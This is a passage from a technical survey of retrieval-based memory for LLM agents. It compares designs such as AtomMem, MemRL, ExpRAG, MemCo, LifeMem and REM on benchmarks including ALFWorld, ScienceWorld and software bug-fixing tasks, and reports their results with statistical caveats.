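Ranking by relevance alone puts the egg first and the sighting of the mug last, whereas the full score puts the sighting first. If only two entries fit in the prompt, the full score gives the agent the mug's location and an example of heating something, which is what it needs. With relevance alone, the agent would get the egg and the cleaning, and would have to search for the mug.

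The ranking depends on the weights. If relevance counted more than three times as much as each of the other two, the egg would come first again. The ranking also assumes that recent entries matter more, which can be wrong. If the agent had seen the mug in a different house an hour ago, it would go to the wrong cabinet because of the same high recency score.

*AtomMem* (Huo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that the value of recency depends on the task. The paper compares several memory designs using the model Qwen3-8B. In six tests, the agent had to answer questions about a few relevant documents shuffled in among hundreds of irrelevant ones. The Generative Agents design averaged 15% on these tests, while plain similarity search averaged 49%. On two web-search benchmarks, the Generative Agents design was slightly ahead, scoring 22% against 20% on one and 30% against 24% on the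 other. Its recency term may have pushed out useful entries in the shuffled tests, where a document's position is unrelated to its relevance. However, the two systems also differed in how they wrote their entries.

Later designs have added more terms to the retrieval score. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, combines recency and importance with separate scores for keyword matches, similarity of meaning, and closeness in place and time.

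### Following links between memories

A search about mugs may miss an entry such as "microwave 1 is in the kitchen" because the entry does not mention a mug. *NeSyFS* (2026) argues that related facts are hard to retrieve together when memory consists of disconnected pieces of text, so its framework for agents that see only part of their world stores knowledge as a graph.

In a graph memory, the nodes are things such as objects, places and events, and the edges are the relations between them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-based Agent Memory*, describe the usual way to search one. The program first finds a few starting nodes, often by similarity. It then follows edges outward for a limited number of steps, or hops, and finally scores what it has reached and discards the weakest results. For the mug task, a search could run like this:

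mug 1 → in → cabinet 3 → in → kitchen → contains → microwave 1

Three hops lead from the mug to the appliance that can heat it. The last step, discarding weak results, is essential because the number of nodes reached grows quickly with each hop. If every node led to ten new ones, three hops would reach 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 nodes.

Edges can also have dates. Yang and colleagues describe a system called Zep, which records when each fact becomes valid and when it expires. If the agent moves the mug and records the move, a search can leave out the old location. Other systems link short summaries to the full records, so the program can match a summary first and then follow the link to the details. In all these designs, a search can only follow links that already exist.

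### When to search, and who decides

The simplest schedule is to search once, at the start of the episode, with the task description as the query. The retrieved examples then stay in the prompt until the episode ends. This takes little compute, but the agent searches before it has run into the difficulties it may need help with.

The alternative is to search again before every action. When ExpRAG does this, its query is the trajectory so far, so an agent holding a mug in front of a closed microwave can retrieve an episode that included a similar situation. Each new search changes the beginning of the prompt, so the model must reprocess the whole prompt instead of reusing earlier computation. Ferraz and colleagues also describe "context churn", in which the agent's past actions stay in the prompt but the examples that led to them disappear. This can make later decisions less consistent. In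 their experiments, repeated searching helped in some settings and hurt in others.

A third option is to give the model a search tool and let it choose when to search and what query to write. In one of Huo and colleagues' examples, an agent that needs the release dates of two films reads the first date, saves it, and searches its memory for the second. Yang and colleagues describe agents that split a complex question into parts, search several times and stop when they have enough evidence. Some agents write database queries instead of plain text. But the model has not yet seen what the store contains, so it can only search for things it predicts may be there.

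### Learning to manage memory

The rules so far are fixed in advance by a designer. Three systems replace some of them with reinforcement learning.

**AtomMem** trains the agent's own model to manage memory within a task. At each step, the model can create, read, update or delete entries as well as act on the task. A read returns the six entries most similar to a query that the model writes. One entry, the scratchpad, appears in the prompt at every step without a search. The memory starts empty for each task, so it carries no lessons from one task to the next.

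The only reward comes at the end of the task. For questions about documents, the answer must match the correct one exactly, and for web searches another language model judges it. The training method, GRPO, runs the same task several times and compares each reward rᵢ with the average of the group G:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/|G|) Σⱼ rⱼ

If one of four attempts succeeds, the average is 0.25. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Training makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempt more likely, including its memory operations, and everything in the failed attempts less likely. A useless note in a successful attempt therefore gets the same credit as the note that supplied the answer, a weakness that Huo and colleagues acknowledge.

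Training raised AtomMem's average score from 50.3 to 58.8. A-MEM, the best of the untrained systems, averaged 51.4. MemAgent, which is also trained by reinforcement learning and rewrites a single summary at every step, averaged 56.7 and did slightly better than AtomMem on one web benchmark. After training, AtomMem read from memory less often and wrote to it more often on the document questions. Removing the update operation lowered scores by 5 to 7 points, while removing deletion lowered them by about 1 point at most. The facts in these documents did not conflict, so deletion may matter more in tasks where facts change.

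**MemRL** leaves the model unchanged and learns a number for each memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, store every experience with an embedding of the request that led to it and a value Q, which estimates how useful the experience has been. Retrieval has two phases. A similarity search first draws up a shortlist and drops any entry below a minimum similarity. The program then reranks the shortlist by a mixture of similarity and Q:

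score = (1 − λ) · similarity + λ · Q

Both quantities are standardised first so that they are on the same scale. After the task, the program updates the value of every entry that was in the prompt:

Q_new = Q_old + α (r − Q_old)

Here r is the reward and α sets the speed of learning. With α = 0.2, an entry that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a success, then falls to 0.48 if the next task fails.

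In the main test, agents worked through the same tasks ten times, so their final success rates reflect both general lessons and remembered solutions. In a second test, the researchers froze the memory and gave the agents new tasks.

| Method | Repeated tasks, average of five benchmarks | New tasks, average of four benchmarks | New ALFWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 63.1% | 70.9% | 83.6% |
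| Similarity search | 67.9% | 76.5% | 95.0% |
| MemP, a store of procedures | 73.6% | 76.6% | 92.1% |
| MemRL | 77.2% | 79.4% | 97.9% |

On new tasks, ordinary similarity search accounted for most of the improvement over having no memory, and MemRL's learned values added about three percentage points. The ALFWorld figures are consistent with 137 successes out of 140 for MemRL and 133 for similarity search, a difference of four tasks.

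An experiment that varied λ gives more direct evidence that the mixture helps. In tasks that involve operating a computer system, an equal mixture of similarity and Q (λ = 0.5) worked best. With similarity alone, performance stopped improving, and with Q alone it became unstable. About 12% of the entries with the highest Q values came from failed attempts, so a rule that kept only successes would have discarded them.

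Q measures how often tasks succeed when an entry is in the prompt, but not how much the entry contributes to that success. If an agent solves 95% of one kind of task without help, an entry that neither helps nor hurts will end up with a value near 0.95 when it is retrieved for those tasks. When several entries are in the prompt, they all get credit for the same result.

***Memory-R1*** (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains two models, a memory manager and an answer agent, to handle questions about long conversations. For each new piece of information, the manager chooses among the same four operations as Mem0. When a question arrives, a similarity search returns 60 entries, and the answer agent picks out the relevant ones before it answers. Training rewards both models when the final answer exactly matches the correct one, so nobody has to label which entries are useful.

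In one example, a user adopted a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. An untrained manager treated the second adoption as a contradiction and deleted the entry about Buddy, whereas the trained manager updated the entry to include both dogs.

Yan and colleagues trained Memory-R1 on only 152 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, and tested it on 1,307 others. With Llama-3.1-8B, Memory-R1 scored 45.0 on F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct one, and Mem0 scored 30.4. Much of that gap is due to training in general, because a version trained to imitate examples from GPT-5 scored 42.8. Having the answer agent choose among the 60 retrieved entries, rather than use them all, modestly raised the share of answers that a language-model judge accepted, from 60.1% to 62.7%.

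### Similarity is only a proxy

An ideal search would rank each entry m by how much it improves the agent's chances:

gain(m) = Pr(success with m) − Pr(success without m)

Similarity is easy to compute and often a good substitute for this quantity. When Huo and colleagues replaced AtomMem's similarity search with a random choice of entries, the average score on three sets of document questions fell from 66.5 to 59.1. With only the scratchpad and no searchable store, the average was 57.5. Random entries therefore helped little, and most of the store's benefit came from retrieving similar ones.

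Retrieval by similarity fails when the connection between a memory and a request depends on outside knowledge. For example, a user with a nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe. The allergy matters because macarons contain almond flour, but the request does not mention nuts. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 125 such cases in *Keep It InMind*. GPT-5-mini handled 84.0% of them correctly when the relevant fact was in its context window, but at most 16.0% when it had to rely on retrieval. The systems tested included graph memories and an agent that could search for up to fifteen steps. Most had stored the facts and could repeat them when asked directly.

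The benchmark deliberately excludes easy cases, discarding the 700 of 1,000 candidates in which the memory resembled the request. The results therefore show how badly similarity search can fail, but not how often it does. A simple alternative, keeping a short profile of the user in the prompt at all times, did much better and raised the score to 68.8%.

*Jetriever* solves most of the same cases by replacing the similarity search with Jev, a language model adapted to return a probability instead of text, which scores every stored entry against the request. Each request came with 241 stored exchanges, of which one was relevant. *Jetriever* ranked that one first in 84.8% of cases, BM25 in 1.6%, and a small embedding model in none. GPT-5-mini handled 76.0% of the requests correctly with the top five exchanges in its prompt.

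A further comparison on 20 of the cases suggests that general knowledge is not enough to rank the right exchange first. Jev and an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-9B, both placed the right exchange among the top 50 in 18 cases. Jev ranked it first in 17 cases and Qwen in 8, because Qwen gave high scores to many loosely related exchanges.

Judging every entry cost an average of 0.8 cents per request. An agent that did this before each of 30 actions, with a store of the same size, would spend about 25 cents per episode. The cost grows in proportion to the store's size.

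These tests involve answering a user, but an agent choosing its next action has the same problem. If its task is to heat a mug, the most similar entry might describe heating a mug in another house, which adds nothing if the model already knows how to use a microwave. A note that the microwave in this kitchen is broken would change what the agent does, even though it doesn't mention a mug.

Partial observation causes another problem that better embeddings cannot fix. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) uses the term perceptual aliasing for states that look alike but may call for different actions. The kitchen with three closed cabinets looks the same before and after the agent has found cabinet A empty, so a query built only from the current observation is the same both times. If the store hasn't changed, it returns the same entries, which may send the agent back to A. *Towards Safe World Models*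 (2026) notes that predictions made when states are confused in this way can be consistent with one another and still lead to the wrong choice.

Learned values alone do not solve this problem. If the memory "the mug is in cabinet 3" is true in half of the episodes that look alike at the start, its value in MemRL will settle at an average over all of them. An older method, which *Uncertainty Maximization in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) attributes to McCallum, used differences in past reward to tell apart states that looked identical.

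The more common remedy is to add recent observations and actions, such as "opened A, empty", to the query. *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations* (2023) points out that this approach does not scale when the deciding observation was made long ago. A single line in a long history may also have little effect on the embedding of the whole. An agent can avoid searching for such facts by keeping them in an entry that it reads at every step, like AtomMem's scratchpad. Removing the scratchpad from the trained AtomMem agent lowered its scores on the document questions by 6 to 11 points.

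## Does retrieved experience help agents finish multi-step tasks?

The early evidence came from ALFWorld in 2023. Reflexion, whose agent writes a self-criticism after each failure, solved 130 of 134 tasks within 12 rounds of attempts. That put it 22 percentage points ahead of its baseline, ReAct, a simple agent that writes out its reasoning before each action and carries nothing over between attempts. ExpeL, which draws lessons from a set of training tasks, had one attempt at each test task and solved 59%, against 40% for ReAct.

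ExpeL is a better test of transfer than Reflexion, whose agent retried the same rooms. But ExpeL's agent received both written lessons and complete successful episodes, and the main comparison doesn't separate their effects. ExpRAG uses only the episodes.

### A fixed bank of expert episodes

Ferraz and colleagues tested ExpRAG with a bank of episodes that the agent can read but not change. A scripted expert, a program that comes with each environment, produced the episodes by attempting the training tasks. The bank includes both its successes and its failures.

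The researchers split the tasks into easy and hard groups. In ALFWorld, the easy tasks are placing an object, cleaning an object and then placing it, and examining an object under a lamp. The hard tasks are heating an object, cooling an object, and placing two objects of the same kind. The test set has 73 easy and 61 hard tasks, all in new rooms. ScienceWorld has 149 test tasks, and only a full score counts as a success.

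All the agents were small open models. The table shows each model's success rate without memory and in its best ExpRAG setting. Neither case involved training.

| Model | ALFWorld, no memory | ALFWorld, ExpRAG | ScienceWorld, no memory | ScienceWorld, ExpRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 4.5% | 64.2% | 10.4% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 7.5% | 47.8% | 7.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 29.9% | 83.6% | 2.0% | 12.8% |
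| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 5.2% | 81.3% | 3.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 5.2% | 25.4% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.7% | 20.9% | 2.0% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 19.5% |

These figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from up to 18 settings compared on the test tasks themselves. But the gains don't depend on choosing the best setting. Ministral's worst setting still reached 26% on ALFWorld and 19% on ScienceWorld.

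### How many episodes, and how often to search

For Ministral, with both task groups in the bank, the number of retrieved episodes (K) mattered much more than how often the agent searched:

| K | ALFWorld, one search | ALFWorld, search at every step | ScienceWorld, one search | ScienceWorld, search at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.3% | 41.0% | 26.6% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 53.4% | 34.7% | 34.2% |
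| 4 | 64.2% | 63.8% | 33.6% | 35.2% |

Each increase in K, the number of episodes retrieved, helped on ALFWorld, although on ScienceWorld the gains stopped at two. Searching at every step made little difference overall, but with K = 4 on ALFWorld, it raised success from 63% to 71% on easy tasks and lowered it from 65% to 56% on hard ones.

The number of retrieved episodes that help an agent may depend partly on its model. Qwen 2.5-7B-1M, a variant with extra training on long inputs, rose from 11% to 23% on ScienceWorld as K increased from 1 to 4, while the ordinary Qwen 2.5-7B stayed near 12%. The models' training differs in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

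The layout of the episodes in the prompt can matter more than their number. With four episodes from ALFWorld, Qwen 2.5-7B succeeded in 83.6% of tasks when the episodes were formatted as a structured list of messages (JSON), but in only 1.5% when the same episodes were plain text. Ministral's success rate fell far less, from 64.2% to 48.5%, and Gemma did better with plain text on ScienceWorld. A memory design may therefore perform poorly because of how its episodes are formatted.

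### Strategy or imitation?

An agent could learn a strategy from an expert episode, or only the format of a valid command. The agents without memory had a list of command templates but no worked example, so they had to learn both.

Limiting the agent to the half of the memory bank with the wrong difficulty helps separate these effects. Without memory, Ministral solved 0% of hard ALFWorld tasks. With one search and only easy episodes to retrieve, it solved 5%, 11% and 7% for K = 1, 2 and 4. With hard episodes, it solved 34%, 47% and 63%. An easy episode shows how to find an object and put it somewhere, but not how to cool it in the fridge, and most of the benefit on these tasks came from episodes that showed this step.

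The result was different in the reverse test, which used hard episodes on easy tasks. Ministral rose from 8% without memory to 40% with four hard episodes and 63% with four easy ones, so the mismatched episodes produced more than half the gain of the matched ones. Some of that gain may come from learning strategy, since a heating task also involves finding and placing an object, but much of it could come from learning the command format. Qwen 2.5-7B also gained from mismatched episodes on hard tasks, rising from 23% without memory to between 31% and 54% with easy episodes, depending on K, and to between 62% and 80% with hard ones. Ferraz and colleagues suspect that this model may have encountered ALFWorld in training, which would explain its high starting point.

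No condition gave the model one fixed example for every task. That control would show more directly how much the search itself contributes.

The comparison with other memory designs is weaker still. For Qwen 2.5-7B on ALFWorld, Ferraz and colleagues compare ExpRAG's 83.6% with 42.7% for Reflexion, 34.7% for A-MEM and 33.6% for Mem0. They took the last three figures from other papers, whose prompts and test conditions may differ, and they advise reading the comparison qualitatively. ExpRAG also started with more than 3,500 expert episodes, while Reflexion has to learn from its own failures, so the gap reflects the supply of good experience as much as the design of the store.

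### Training a model to use what it retrieves

An alternative to retrieving past episodes is to train the model on them. Ferraz and colleagues did this with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. When the training data covered every task type, Qwen 2.5-7B reached 94.1% on ALFWorld without any memory, ten points more than ExpRAG achieved without training.

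Trained models did much worse on unfamiliar types of task. After training on easy tasks alone, Ministral solved 98.6% of the easy test tasks but only 34.4% of the hard ones. The researchers then trained another copy on the same easy tasks with two retrieved episodes in every prompt, a method called ExpRAG-LoRA. The table shows success rates on hard tasks. "With memory" means the agent had access to expert episodes of hard tasks during the test.

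| Model | Environment | Ordinary training, no memory | Ordinary training, with memory | ExpRAG-LoRA, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | ALFWorld | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 3-4B | ALFWorld | 1.6% | 3.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 21.3% | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | ALFWorld | 23.0% | 68.9% | 91.8% |
| Ministral 3-8B | ScienceWorld | 15.6% | 28.1% | 42.2% |
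| Gemma 3-4B | ScienceWorld | 6.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | ScienceWorld | 7.8% | 23.4% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | ScienceWorld | 14.1% | 12.5% | 29.7% |

On ALFWorld, Ministral's success rate rose from 34.4% to 88.5%, or from 21 to 54 of 61 tasks. Over three runs, ExpRAG-LoRA averaged 91.8%. On ScienceWorld, Ministral rose from 10 to 27 successes in 64 tasks, a clear gain that still left most tasks unsolved. Gemma did not improve on ScienceWorld.

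A likely explanation is that ordinary training rewards the model for storing procedures in its weights. If the prompt includes a similar episode during training, the model can instead learn to adapt what it reads, and this skill carries over when the episodes describe a new procedure. However, although the model was not trained on the hard tasks, it could retrieve demonstrations of them. For ALFWorld, the bank held 1,805 expert attempts at heating, cooling and two-object tasks, so the result shows that the agent could follow new demonstrations, not that it could work out new procedures alone.

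### When the bank is small, irrelevant or full of failures

Few real agents have thousands of expert episodes for their next task. The researchers therefore kept Ministral's weights fixed and replaced the bank with poorer ones. The figures below are averages over three runs on hard tasks.

| Contents of the bank | ALFWorld, untrained | ALFWorld, ExpRAG-LoRA | ScienceWorld, untrained | ScienceWorld, ExpRAG-LoRA |
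|---|---|---|---|---|
| All expert episodes of hard tasks | 44.3% | 91.8% | 20.3% | 47.9% |
| Five expert episodes per task type | 36.1% | 83.6% | 22.9% | 54.7% |
| Episodes from a larger language model | 44.3% | 90.2% | 26.6% | 38.0% |
| Expert episodes of easy tasks only | 8.7% | 41.5% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| The agent's own first attempts | 0.0% | 60.7% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Nothing | 0.0% | 30.6% | 4.7% | 3.1% |

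The relevance of the stored episodes mattered more than their number. In ALFWorld, fifteen relevant episodes, five for each hard task type, were nearly as useful as 1,805 episodes and far more useful than 1,748 episodes of easy tasks. Episodes from a 70-billion-parameter Qwen model also worked almost as well on ALFWorld as those from a scripted expert.

The trained agent's success rate on the hard ALFWorld tasks rose from 30.6% to 60.7% when it read logs of the agent's own 61 first attempts, all of which had failed. These failures probably came from the untrained model, because the trained agent solves about 31% of the tasks with an empty memory bank. The agent was also retrying the same tasks, as in Reflexion, so the logs may have supplied object locations rather than general lessons.

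Adding the agent's own attempts to the small expert bank lowered ExpRAG-LoRA's success rate from 54.7% to 14.1% on ScienceWorld and from 83.6% to 70.5% on ALFWorld. The agent retrieved only two episodes at a time, and its own failed attempt at a task matches the task description perfectly, so failed attempts may have displaced the expert's solutions.

Training with retrieval also lowers performance when there is nothing to retrieve. With an empty bank, ExpRAG-LoRA solved 3.1% of the hard ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 14.6% for the model with ordinary training.

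### Agents that collect their own experience

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) uses no scripted expert. Its agents start with an empty store and add an entry after each task in a stream. The environment reports whether the agent succeeded. The paper introduced the name ExpRAG, but in its version the store grows as the agent works, and the prompt includes up to four similar episodes.

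Two other designs help explain the results. ExpRecent gives the agent condensed records of its most recent tasks, whether or not they resemble the current one. ReMem retrieves similar episodes and lets the model discard unhelpful ones or reason further before it acts.

| Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ALFWorld | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ScienceWorld | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ALFWorld | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ScienceWorld |
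|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 51% | 44% | 24% | 34% |
| Mem0 | 51% | 37% | 27% | 32% |
| A-MEM | 48% | 33% | 25% | 36% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 49% | 34% | 26% | 33% |
| ExpRecent | 66% | 49% | 37% | 53% |
| ExpRAG | 74% | 46% | 59% | 53% |
| ReMem | 92% | 62% | 66% | 58% |

The gains on ALFWorld therefore hold without an expert and with stronger models than Ministral. The comparison of memory designs is also fairer here, because every agent faced the same tasks with the same underlying model. Complete episodes again did better than Mem0 and A-MEM, although ReMem's developers also implemented the methods they compared it with.

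ExpRecent, which supplies recent episodes instead of similar ones, is close to the missing control. On ALFWorld, it improved on ReAct by 15 points with Claude and 13 with Gemini, compared with 23 and 35 for ExpRAG. On ScienceWorld, choosing episodes by similarity gave neither model any further gain. The prompt also included fixed worked examples, which makes it less likely that the agents were learning only the command format from the episodes.

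On the grid world BabyAI, Gemini solved 61% of tasks with a plain prompt and at most 56% with any memory design. Wei and colleagues found that ReMem's gains correlated with how similar a benchmark's tasks were to one another (0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude). Claude with ExpRAG did better when harder tasks came first, solving 87% of ALFWorld tasks in that order and 77% when easier tasks came first.

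Keeping failed episodes affected the two models differently. On ALFWorld, Gemini with ExpRAG fell from 59% to 25%, about the same as ReAct. Claude with ExpRAG went from 74% to 76% on ALFWorld but fell from 46% to 27% on ScienceWorld. ReMem lost less. Gemini fell from 66% to 57% on ALFWorld, and Claude lost nothing in either environment. A plain store of complete episodes may therefore need a reliable way to tell which episodes succeeded, which this benchmark provides but many real tasks don't.

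### New rooms

An agent working through a stream of tasks benefits when similar situations recur. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates collecting experience from testing. Several agents (four in ALFWorld) work in different parts of an environment. Each keeps a local memory of its own surroundings and contributes general procedures to a shared one. The researchers then freeze both memories and test the agents on other tasks, including some in new rooms.

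Sharing requires a rule for deciding which procedures are reliable. A program removes specific objects and places from each record, then counts the episodes that support it (n⁺) and contradict it (n⁻). With s = n⁺ + n⁻, it calculates a cautious estimate of the success rate, known as the Wilson lower bound:

W = [n⁺ + z²/2 − z√(n⁺n⁻/s + z²/4)] / (s + z²)

MemCo uses z ≈ 1.645 and shares a record if W is at least 0.35. A procedure that worked in its only recorded episode scores 0.27, so it stays local. MemCo would share a procedure that worked in two of two episodes (0.43) or three of four (0.36), but not one that worked in two of three (0.25).

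When an agent needs advice, MemCo selects records that fit the current state, the stage of the task and the goal, instead of running a general similarity search. The table compares MemCo with using no store, with MemRL, and with G-Memory, another system that shares experience.

| Model and test | No store | MemRL | G-Memory | MemCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld, new rooms | 46.3% | 49.4% | 53.8% | 82.8% |
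| Qwen3-32B, ALFWorld, new rooms | 79.7% | 77.9% | 87.2% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ALFWorld, new rooms | 35.7% | 34.4% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, ScienceWorld | 13.8% | 8.3% | 21.7% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, PDDL planning puzzles | 57.8% | 55.6% | 58.9% | 55.6% |

These agents choose from a list of available actions at each step, so a memory can't help much just by teaching them the command format. With Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, MemCo did better with a limit of 30 actions than the agent without a store did with 50, so extra speed doesn't explain the gain either.

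The shared procedures were what transferred to new rooms, where Qwen3-32B succeeded in 89.6% of tasks with only local memory, 97.1% with only shared memory and 97.9% with both. Selecting entries also mattered, since putting a fixed set of five local and five shared entries in every prompt lowered success in new rooms by 16 points.

This result has two limitations. Liao and colleagues wrote separate rules for each benchmark to replace specific objects with general roles, so the agents didn't work out all of the abstractions themselves. MemRL, which did well on new ALFWorld tasks in its own paper, gave almost no benefit in Liao and colleagues' tests, though the two papers used different models and set-ups.

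### New environments

A new room in ALFWorld still has the same commands and kinds of task, whereas *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one store for ten environments, including household games, online shopping and data analysis. Training episodes are added to the store one environment at a time. LifeMem groups episodes that follow a similar workflow and writes a general skill for each group. At test time, the agent receives up to four similar episodes from its current environment, along with the skills linked to them.

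These results don't measure how well agents learn from their own experience, because most of the 12,489 training episodes came with the benchmarks and GPT-4.1 generated another 2,310. GPT-4.1 is a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, one of the three agents tested. The table gives scores without memory and with LifeMem.

| Type of task | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
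| Household and science games | 10.6 → 45.7 | 39.0 → 55.0 | 28.1 → 55.6 |
| Using software tools | 35.2 → 37.9 | 49.3 → 52.7 | 39.0 → 44.1 |
| Web search and shopping | 32.5 → 39.5 | 30.0 → 40.0 | 35.0 → 42.0 |
| Data analysis | 73.5 → 68.8 | 37.5 → 68.8 | 37.5 → 70.0 |
| Web browsing | 14.7 → 41.2 | 48.1 → 34.1 | 32.0 → 32.6 |
| Average over all test sets | 28.8 → 44.1 | 41.1 → 48.0 | 34.0 → 46.5 |

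All three models made large gains on the household and science games, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, while the gains in tool use were small. DeepSeek lost 14 points on web browsing. GPT-4o-mini's apparent loss on data analysis is less certain, because its baseline score of 73.5% doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 80 test tasks, unlike the other scores in that row. The baseline may have covered a different number of tasks.

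Again, most of the benefit came from complete episodes. GPT-4o-mini averaged 28.8 without memory, 37.6 with only the skills, 42.8 with only the episodes and 44.1 with both. ExpeL, which the researchers ran on the same data, reached 41.9.

Adding new environments to LifeMem's store did not, on average, reduce its performance on earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues measured the relative change in each score from when the agent had learned a task to the end of the sequence. With GPT-4o-mini, the average change was +5.7% for LifeMem and −7.0% for Synapse, a method that retrieves episodes without grouping them. Part of the difference may come from a simple filter that limits LifeMem's retrieval to episodes from the current environment. LifeMem also benefited from the orderly sequence, and its average score fell from 44.1 to 39.6 when tasks from all the environments arrived in random order.

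The skills were more useful when the agent had no closely matching episodes. On FEVER, a fact-checking task absent from the training data, GPT-4o-mini scored 40% without memory, 47% with skills alone and 49% with skills and episodes. A second transfer test used customer-service tasks for an airline, after training on similar tasks for a shop. Success rose from 32% to 38%, with or without the episodes. The airline set, part of τ-bench, has only 50 tasks, so the gain is three more successes. The paper's list of training data also names the airline set, but the listed size matches the shop set, which suggests a labelling error.

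## When does a correct memory fail to help, or do harm?

A memory store can fail because the search misses the relevant entry. An oracle test rules this out by giving the agent an entry known to be relevant. Two groups ran such tests on the same 99 software bugs. In both tests, the raw transcript of the relevant episode hardly changed how many bugs the agent fixed.

### Related bugs

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Context Bench*, built their tasks from public projects on GitHub, where developers describe a bug in an "issue" and submit the code that fixes it in a "pull request". Both often refer to other issues and pull requests, and the researchers followed these references to find pairs of related bugs. Claude Code, a coding agent, first attempted 300 bugs using Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then attempted 99 related bugs under five conditions. A bug counted as resolved if the agent's code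 passed the tests for that bug and broke nothing that had worked before.

| What the agent received | Bugs resolved, out of 99 |
|---|---|
| No past episodes | 26 |
| All 300 transcripts, to search as it liked | 26 |
| The transcript of the related episode | 27 |
| All 300 summaries, to search as it liked | 22 |
| The summary of the related episode | 34 |

Each summary was the closing part of a transcript and averaged 217 tokens, compared with about 25,600 for a full transcript. The right summary seemed to help a good deal, but when the agent had to choose one itself, it picked the right one for only 36% of the bugs and resolved slightly fewer bugs than it did with no memory.

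Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, repeated the oracle tests with the same model in a different agent program, and the eight-bug gain from the related summary disappeared. Their agent resolved 23 bugs without memory, 23 with the related summary, 24 with the related transcript and 23 with a summary of an unrelated episode.

The agent program may explain the difference, or it may be chance. Each group ran its oracle conditions only once, and Chen and colleagues' agent resolved 23, 26 and 25 bugs in three identical runs without memory. On the full benchmark of 376 related bugs, Zhu and colleagues found that the right summary helped all five agents they tested, by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points. A correct summary therefore probably helps a little, though less than the result on 99 bugs suggests.

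"Correct" here means only that the researchers checked that the two bugs were related. They did not check that the agent had fixed the first one, so the correct episode may describe a wrong fix.

### REM

Chen and colleagues argue that the form of a memory and the moment when the agent sees it matter more than finding it. Their system, REM (Reusable Experience Memory), works in four steps:

1. **Storing.** A program removes the results of tool calls from a transcript. A model then extracts set items, such as the cause of the bug, the files changed and the tests run. The program arranges these under the four phases of the work: locating the bug, understanding it, fixing it and verifying the fix. The resulting document averages 270 tokens.
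2. **Retrieving.** A similarity search selects five documents for a new bug, and a model picks one. The agent reads it first, and it stays in the context window.
3. **Waiting.** REM also keeps a longer record of the past episode's edits and checks, up to 12,000 characters. The agent sees this record only if a test of its own fix fails, which happened in 58% of runs.
4. **Removing.** The record appears in the prompt for one turn, and then the program deletes it. Whatever the agent wrote in response stays in the history.

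Over three runs, the agent resolved 27, 29 and 26 bugs with REM, an average of 27.6%, compared with 24.9% without memory. This gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The test uses only the 32 cases in which the agent resolved a bug under one condition but not the other. The agent succeeded with REM in 20 of these cases and without memory in 12. If memory made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

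The savings are clearer. REM cut the cost per bug by 17%, and each of its three runs was cheaper than every run without memory. The average time per bug fell from 11.9 to 8.8 minutes.

To find out which steps mattered, the researchers kept the short document and changed only how the longer record was handled. Costs are token counts weighted by the price of each token type.

| When the agent saw the longer record | Bugs resolved, out of 297 attempts | Cost per bug |
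|---|---|---|
| Never | 80 | 374,000 |
| From its first edit | 75 | 423,000 |
| After a failed test, then permanently | 74 | 353,000 |
| After a failed test, for one turn (REM) | 82 | 374,000 |
| No memory of any kind | 74 | 452,000 |

The short document alone accounts for six of the eight extra bugs and all of the savings. Showing the longer record too early, or leaving it in place, appeared to cancel most or all of the benefit. But none of the differences between REM and the other versions is statistically significant, though the difference from the permanent record comes closest (p = 0.08).

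Another system, ExpWeaver, provides some support for recall on demand. Its agent decides during a task when to retrieve. In a test on ALFWorld, summarised in *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026), a paper on how agents turn stored experience into skill, the agent scored 83.3 with the retrieved text and 75.4 when the researchers blanked that text out. The retrieved content therefore helped, beyond any benefit from pausing to search.

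### Finding an episode and using it

REM's documents are easy to search. The related episode came first for 66.7% of the bugs when a person designed the list of items to extract, and for 68.7% when a model did. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the figure was 55.6% for LangMem, which stores short extracted memories, and 25.3% for Mem0. Those systems used their own search settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the entries' form. REM also has a model choose among the top results, but without this step it still reached 65.7% with the hand-designed list.

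For one bug in the web framework Django, Mem0 recorded only that a form field could show duplicate options. LangMem also recorded that this happened because a database query returned the same object once for every matching related object. LangMem's entry therefore has more detail for a search to match and for a programmer to use.

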